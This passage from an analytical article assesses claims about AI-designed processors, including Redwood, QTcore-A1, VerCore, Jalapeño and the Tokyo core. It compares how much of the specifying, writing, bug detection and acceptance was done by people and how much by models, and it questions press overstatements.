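OpenAI has applied the same method to AMD's designs. It reports improvements of up to 14% on AMD's leading graphics processor, in some combination of power, performance and area, and says AMD verified smaller gains on a future general-purpose processor. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing. These results are somewhat stronger evidence than the Jalapeño figures, because AMD had its own heavily optimised circuits and good reason to reject changes that did not help. But OpenAI is still the one reporting them, and 14% is the best result.

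OpenAI also tested five models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small RISC-V processors whose code is public. Each model tried to make an existing processor faster in one task and designed a processor from written requirements in the other. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or grew to more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions the design could execute per second, estimated from simulations and the clock rate Yosys predicted.

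All five models scored higher when they started from the requirements than when they improved an existing processor. OpenAI's explanation is that models starting from the requirements could leave out features of the original, such as extra instructions and performance counters, that do little for speed on the test programs. Those designs did not have to behave exactly like the original, so part of the higher score may have come from leaving out features rather than from greater skill at design. Anyone can download the two processors and try a similar test, but reproducing OpenAI's scores would also require its test programs and settings.

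### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, makes a much broader claim for Redwood, its processor for running language models in robots and other small devices. In *Redwood* (2026), the company reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification, from which its AI system generated the RTL, the tests, formal proofs and the processor's software in under two weeks, with "no human intervention below the specification".

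The boundary in that phrase leaves people plenty of room to contribute. Architect Labs says its system can put a changed specification through verification and onto the hardware in under 48 hours. An architect who disliked a result could therefore change the specification and wait for a new version. Much of the human work on the second Johns Hopkins chip was clarifying requirements, which would count here as specifying. The length of Redwood's specification and the number of times the architects revised it would show how much they left to the system, but the paper's abstract gives neither.

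Every block reached 95% coverage, according to the company, and the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, reports that this applies to both code coverage and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercise. Tests can exercise code and still miss a bug in it, as the check with 20 and 30 did when it exercised the adder's only working line but missed the overflow bug. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a list that the tests have reached, so it depends on the list, which the system that designed Redwood may also have written. A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property that its author chose to prove.

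iXBT also reports that the first version to move from simulation to an FPGA showed no errors there. This is a good result for a new accelerator, and it suggests that the earlier tests were useful. It doesn't reveal how many bugs the system had already found and repaired, or what remained in situations that the FPGA never met. A better independent check is that a small version, Redwood Nano, runs existing language models such as Llama and Qwen. A serious mistake in the arithmetic would probably have turned their output into nonsense.

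Redwood's headline comparison is with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. The speeds that iXBT gives for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters are:

| Hardware | Clock (MHz) | Tokens per second | How the company got the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA | 250 | 12.1 | Measured |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 | 28 | Measured |
| Redwood in an 8-nanometre Samsung process | Not stated | 49 | Projected |

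The existing hardware is less than half as fast as Nvidia's. The projected chip would be 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's and use about half the power, 1.335 watts against 2.59. Multiplying the FPGA's speed by the ratio of the first two clock rates gives 49.4 tokens per second, almost exactly the projection. Architect Labs therefore seems to have assumed that a manufactured Redwood could run at about the Jetson's clock rate, with memory fast enough to keep up. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) confirms that the company based its estimate on measurements from the FPGA.

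Architect Labs still has to produce Redwood's physical layout, check its timing and prepare the design for a factory before tapeout. It projected the chip's speed and power for Samsung's process but plans to use TSMC, so the final figures could differ even if the projection is sound. The company calls Redwood the first "production-worthy" accelerator that an AI system designed from end to end, which is premature because the design has no finished layout.

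Neither the abstract nor the press coverage mentions any release of Redwood's specification, logs or RTL. Verkor published its whole brief for VerCore. An outsider with access to the FPGA could measure Redwood's speed and compare its answers with those of the same language model on other hardware. To test the claim about human intervention, they would need the logs and every version of the specification.

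In November Architect Labs presented a processor called Frostbite, and it says agents also developed the instruction set. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that people chose the programs the processor should run well and the criteria for judging it. In calculations made before manufacturing, Frostbite did 6.02 times as much work per watt as an unnamed conventional core on the ten programs used to tune it, but 3.83 times as much on 15 others. The people's choice of programs therefore affected the result, even though agents did the design. Architect Labs plans to publish Frostbite's RTL and instruction set, which would let outsiders test the processor on their own programs.

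## What prompt counts and transcripts show across the cases

The table below compares these chips by who did each of the six jobs. "Shared" means that people and models both made a known contribution, and "not recorded" means that it is unclear from the published accounts who did the job. The table leaves out wrappers.

| Case | Specifying | Writing | Detecting | Diagnosing | Repairing | Accepting |
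|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small circuits | Human | Model | Shared | Shared | Model | Human |
| QTcore-A1 | Shared | Model | Human | Shared | Model | Human |
| QTcore-C1 | Shared | Model | Human | Shared | Model | Human |
| Johns Hopkins, first chip | Human | Model | Human | Human | Model | Human |
| Johns Hopkins, second chip | Human | Model | Shared | Not recorded | Model | Human |
| VerCore | Human | Model | Model | Model | Model | Human |
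| Tokyo core | Shared | Model | Model | Model | Model | Shared |
| Jalapeño | Human | Shared | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Human |
| Redwood | Human | Model | Model | Model | Model | Not recorded |

A few entries are less certain than they look. For the first Johns Hopkins chip, "human" under diagnosing covers only the difficult faults, because the team does not say how it handled the simple ones. The Redwood row relies on the company's own statement that nobody intervened below the level of the specification.

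The writing column hardly changes between 2023 and 2026, so "AI wrote the code" is true both of chips whose engineers found every bug and of chips whose AI agents found their own bugs. The big change is in who detects and diagnoses the bugs. People found most of them on the early chips, partly because they had to. Blocklove and colleagues report that when they tried to get ChatGPT to verify QTcore-A1, it repeatedly failed to produce plausible testbenches or test programs, and much of what it wrote did not compile.

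VerCore's agent could do this debugging, at least with Spike to supply the right answers. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) prints part of the agent's report on the broken flush, which covers each step from converting the waveforms into a table to tracing the faulty register write. An agent's debugging leaves a written record like this one, but Pearce's work on the waveforms left almost none.

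Specifying, by contrast, has shifted slightly from models to people. ChatGPT-4 helped to invent QTcore-A1's instruction set, but people gave the agents behind VerCore and Redwood a specification to follow. Krishna and colleagues found that their specification had to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable".

### Counts that cannot be ranked

Most of the teams published a number that seems to measure how much people contributed:

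| Case | Published number | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTcore-A1 | 125 messages | Pearce's side of the conversation | 65 restarts, and all testing outside the chat |
| Johns Hopkins, second chip | 117 iterations | Eight Verilog modules | The testbench conversations, and probably abandoned designs |
| VerCore | One brief of 219 words | The agent's input for the project | Earlier drafts, and knowledge built into the agent |
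| Tokyo core | 11 messages | Three late improvements | The pipeline, out-of-order execution and everything else |
| Redwood | Two architects | The authors of the specification | Its length and the number of revisions |

The order of the first four by size depends on the units. Ranking them as they stand would make VerCore look the most independent of people and QTcore-A1 the least. If Vitolo and colleagues counted regenerated answers among their iterations, the comparable figure for QTcore-A1 is 190, not 125. If they did not, their chip and QTcore-A1 differ by only eight, and the missing testbench conversations could easily reverse the order of the two.

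Krishna and colleagues call the 219-word VerCore brief the "only actual user input", but they presumably learned that it needed a limit on cycles per instruction by running the agent on a brief without one. A fair count of human input would include what people learned from such earlier trials.

Itoh and Kadomoto needed about four human messages for each of their three improvements, close to the five that Pearce sent for QTcore-A1's branch update. The similar counts mean little, because each of Pearce's messages produced text or code for Pearce to check, while agents on the Tokyo core filtered the results before a person had to look at them. Of the 29 versions of that core, 27 reached simulation, six reached an FPGA layout and two ran on the board.

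Scope affects other measures too, such as Jalapeño's nine months, which exclude the work on its architecture.

Logging everything automatically would avoid some of these problems, but the totals would still need checking. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* reports 406 model calls over four runs. For the run that produced the five-stage processor, the log shows about 2,500 output tokens. The processor's main module has 742 lines, so even if the models had written no tests or scripts, that would be fewer than four tokens per line. Verilog usually needs several times that. The log therefore probably missed much of the output, and the real cost was probably somewhat higher than the reported $9.80.

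### Sorting messages by what they add

Counting characters does not solve the problem either. The Johns Hopkins team's short request for new loop variables contained the whole result of a long diagnosis. The message with the simulator's output for the first shift register was probably much longer, though it included no diagnosis.

A fairer count would ignore pasted text and sort each message by what the sender added:

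| Class | What the message adds | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A decision about what the circuit must do | Specifying |
| Request | A call for the next piece of work, with no new decision | None |
| Tool report | Output from a compiler or simulator, without explanation | None |
| Symptom | A description of what goes wrong, or when | Detecting, sometimes part of diagnosing |
| Cause | The reason for the fault | Diagnosing |
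| Remedy | The change that would fix it | Diagnosing and part of repairing |
| Choice | Approval or rejection of an answer, including a restart | Accepting |

A message can belong to more than one class. Credit for an error in a tool report goes to whoever wrote the test. Eight messages from the earlier cases would come out like this:

| Case | Message | Class |
|---|---|---|
| QTcore-A1 | The opening proposal for an 8-bit accumulator design | Requirement |
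| QTcore-A1 | "This looks excellent", then a request for the control unit's definition | Choice and request, plus ten choices for the restarts |
| QTcore-A1 | The shift register "doesn't work if the WIDTH is set to 1" | Symptom |
| Small circuits | The shift register's simulator output | Tool report |
| Johns Hopkins, first chip | "Can you include weights as a parameter", with the other values shared by both layers | Requirement |
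| Johns Hopkins, first chip | A suggestion to flatten the two-dimensional ports | Remedy |
| Johns Hopkins, first chip | A request for new loop variables | Remedy |
| Tokyo core | The orchestrator's request for a predictor fix that could not get stuck | Requirement, from a model |

These examples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, for their proportions to mean anything. But they show that a single message in the published totals can account for many choices. Pearce's message about the control unit, one of the 125, accounts for eleven.

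The same classes also work for messages between agents. On the Tokyo core, a model set a requirement that an engineer would have had to set in 2023. Classifying the orchestrator's 18 tasks along with the 11 human messages would show which ideas came from a person.

Sorting the prompts requires judgement, so two people should do it separately and report how often they agree. They would also have to read the model's answers, because an engineer's "requirement" may repeat something the model had just suggested. Even then, the classification can't measure how many hours an engineer spent finding a symptom described in a prompt.

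At two minutes per message, one person could sort the whole QTcore-A1 conversation in a little over four hours. The best place to start is the 12 messages about bugs in the control unit and datapath, because it is still unclear who should get credit for diagnosing them.

### From AI-written code to an AI-designed processor

The phrase "wholly-AI-written HDL" is a claim about code, and apart from the wrapper it is accurate for QTcore-A1.

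New York University's announcement of the study by Blocklove and colleagues repeated this claim in a quotation from Pearce and added much broader ones. It suggested that the method could let people "without specialized technical skills" design chips, and that designers could no longer need to be fluent in a hardware description language. The study gives little support for either idea. Blocklove and colleagues paired ChatGPT-4 with one experienced engineer (the announcement mentions two) and concluded that the engineer had to intervene because of errors in both the specification and the code. The announcement also reported that back-and-forth with a live engineer produced the best results.

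Tom's Hardware's *Conversation With ChatGPT Was Enough to Develop Part of a CPU* reported that the team had designed a chip "with no hardware definition language", and that ChatGPT had let the engineers "skip the HDL stage". Both statements are false. The processor was written in Verilog, and Yosys could not have built a circuit from the conversation alone. Pearce did skip typing most of the Verilog. The article later contradicts its opening by describing how the engineers and models turned plain English into Verilog.

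The article also describes the chip as manufactured, benchmarked and working in June 2023, months before the first chips were due. The mistake about benchmarking may come from the university's announcement, which stated that the manufacturing run "included the benchmarks and the processor". Those benchmarks were the eight small circuits. Not every error favoured the model. Tom's Hardware described QTcore-A1 as only one element of a processor, when it is a complete, though very small, processor.

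Tom's Hardware covered QTcore-C1 under a bolder headline, *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated*. Tom's Hardware first says that Pearce created the chip "using ChatGPT", and later concedes that ChatGPT did not design all of it. The headline credits ChatGPT with the whole chip, but Pearce chose the main features, wrote the testbenches and decided when the processor was ready.

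NYU had alerted Tom's Hardware to the finished chip, and its engineering school, NYU Tandon, later posted the story on its own site. That post, *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated*, keeps the headline and the credit to Pearce but leaves out the concession. Someone who reads only that page gets the strongest version of the claim, from the university where Pearce worked.

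By comparison, OpenAI's heading for Jalapeño, "We used AI to design the chip", is fairly careful. It presents people as the designers and AI as their tool, but does not indicate how much of the design AI produced.

### What counts as designing

Blocklove and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT works better as a "design assistant" than as a designer, and may act as a "force multiplier" for an experienced engineer. Efabless described GPT-4 as a "pair programmer" on the vector coprocessor from its second contest. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) compares an agent to a junior engineer and calls the human architect the source of design intent. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, later used "force multiplier" too when interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

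The best argument for this view is that the expert was harder to replace. Pearce could probably have written a small 8-bit processor without ChatGPT-4, though more slowly, but ChatGPT-4 needed someone to test its code and recognise a bad answer before it could deliver a working one.

But a replaceable contributor can still be a designer. If a junior engineer proposed most of a processor's instructions, wrote all its logic and fixed each bug the test team reported, colleagues would normally call that person a designer and the testers verification engineers. Commercial teams often divide the work this way. A rule that denied ChatGPT-4 any design credit because Pearce did the testing would also deny it to many human engineers.

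Needing hints is a weak objection for the same reason. One reader of the first Tom's Hardware article called it "cheating" to give the program hints, and another replied with a challenge to train a human engineer to design microprocessors without hints or feedback. Blocklove and colleagues use the stronger word in one place, the caption to their diagram of QTcore-A1's datapath, which credits the design to GPT-4 and only the illustration to a human.

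On balance, ChatGPT-4 did some of the designing on QTcore-A1. The case is strongest for the internal structure, such as the control signals, and weaker for the instruction set, because Pearce fixed the architecture and instruction length in the opening message. "Codesigner", the word the team first used and later dropped, was a reasonable description.

Recent research gives better evidence that models can design something new. Sagar Karandikar and Borivoje Nikolić, at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on ArchAgent, which searches for better cache replacement policies, the rules for what a processor discards when its fast memory is full. According to Tom's Hardware, ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that increased work per clock cycle by 5.3% over the best earlier policy, on recorded activity from Google's multi-core machines. On an older, heavily studied set of single-core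 tests, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

A policy that beats all known policies is harder to dismiss as a copy than a five-stage RISC-V processor is. Karandikar called the result a "first sign of life" for models designing new logic, but said there was "still a lot of human guidance", with people supplying ideas and the model working out the finer details.

Markov pointed out that earlier automation provoked the same debate. Finding the shortest route for a wire once seemed to need human intelligence, but is now an undergraduate exercise. Engineers do not credit Yosys with designing their chips, even though it chooses the gates. If writing Verilog comes to seem equally routine, people may stop counting it as design, and models could get less credit for doing the same work.

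### Engineers and beginners

Each of the early chips came from one engineer or a small team that could read Verilog, so the logs cannot show how someone with less knowledge would have managed. Blocklove and colleagues wanted their experiment to motivate a large user study. They cite a Google study of software development in which more than 10,000 developers used a code-completion model, which shortened the time they spent on each round of coding by 6%.

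A small classroom trial comes closest to testing beginners. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, Krupp, Venn and Wehn (2026) gave 18 German high-school students a chat agent and 90 minutes, including a 15-minute introduction. Only three had heard of chip design, and four had programmed before. Working in eight groups, the students made circuits that draw pictures on a monitor, such as a car the user can steer and an aquarium with swimming fish. All eight designs passed simulation and produced a layout ready for tapeout.

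This result weakens the assumption that only an engineer can use a model to make a chip. But Krupp and colleagues had given the agent step-by-step coding instructions, example designs and fixed names for all the inputs and outputs. An existing circuit handled the timing of the video signal. The students' designs had between 41 and 126 lines of code, and nobody had to invent an instruction set.

The choice of task also made faults much easier to detect. The students pasted the code into a simulator that showed the picture, so anyone could see whether the fish swam. They could specify the design, detect faults and accept the result without knowing Verilog. A wrong bit in a processor's control unit produces no picture, so detecting it requires someone who knows what the processor should have done.

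The simulated picture did not reveal the harder problems. An animation of a tree with falling leaves looked right in simulation but contained Verilog that the synthesis tool could not turn into a circuit, and the group needed several rounds of error reports and corrections from the agent. That design and another were also too big for the standard area, and an instructor had to help because the agent could not solve this alone. The trial had no group of experienced engineers or group working without the agent, so it cannot show how much either expertise or the model contributed.

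### Evidence that would settle the credit

Readers can still use the published QTcore-A1 chats to see who proposed each instruction, and the Johns Hopkins transcripts to see what counted as an iteration. They can also repeat tests on the Verilog. Blocklove and colleagues used a tool called CWEAT to scan QTcore-A1's code for six common types of security weakness and found none. Anyone with the tool could check that result or scan the other public designs.

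Nobody can replay the conversations exactly, because the models give different answers to the same message and each later message depends on the answer before it. OpenAI also controlled the version of ChatGPT-4 that Pearce used. A new attempt would test the method but could not confirm who deserved credit for the original chip.

The most useful addition to future projects would be a list of who wrote each file, including the tests and any reference model. Hsu provides one, which shows that Claude wrote the Verilog, the tests and the layout scripts, while Hsu wrote four specifications of 50 to 100 lines each, a script to start the runs and another to add up the tokens. Such a list would have answered the open questions about VerCore's cache model and the Tokyo core's Python reference model.

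A list of files is not enough to divide credit when people and models edit the same file. In Mohammed's system, the engineer approves each repair and may also change the Verilog or a test by hand. The agent then checks the design again. Mohammed estimates that the agent automated more than 80% of the repetitive coding and first-pass checking, but gives no count to support the figure. A version history that named the author of every change would provide that count. Itoh and Kadomoto already keep most of the necessary information. For each version of the Tokyo core, they save the Verilog, the settings, the logs and the decision to accept or reject that version.

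Teams should also keep every draft of a brief and record the hours people spend on each job, which chat logs leave out.

Researchers cannot separate the engineer's skill from the model's using the record of one project, even a perfect one. To do that, they would need to give the same requirements to several engineers and beginners, with some of each group using a model and some working without one, and judge all the results with tests that no participant had seen. The engineers' expertise would deserve less of the credit if beginners with a model did about as well as engineers with one, and the model would deserve less if engineers working alone did just as well in the same time.

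Each participant would need several attempts, because luck can make a large difference, as it did in the 2023 scripted experiment. Hsu reports an average of 2.8 Verilog bugs per run over ten earlier runs, but only one run for each result in the paper.
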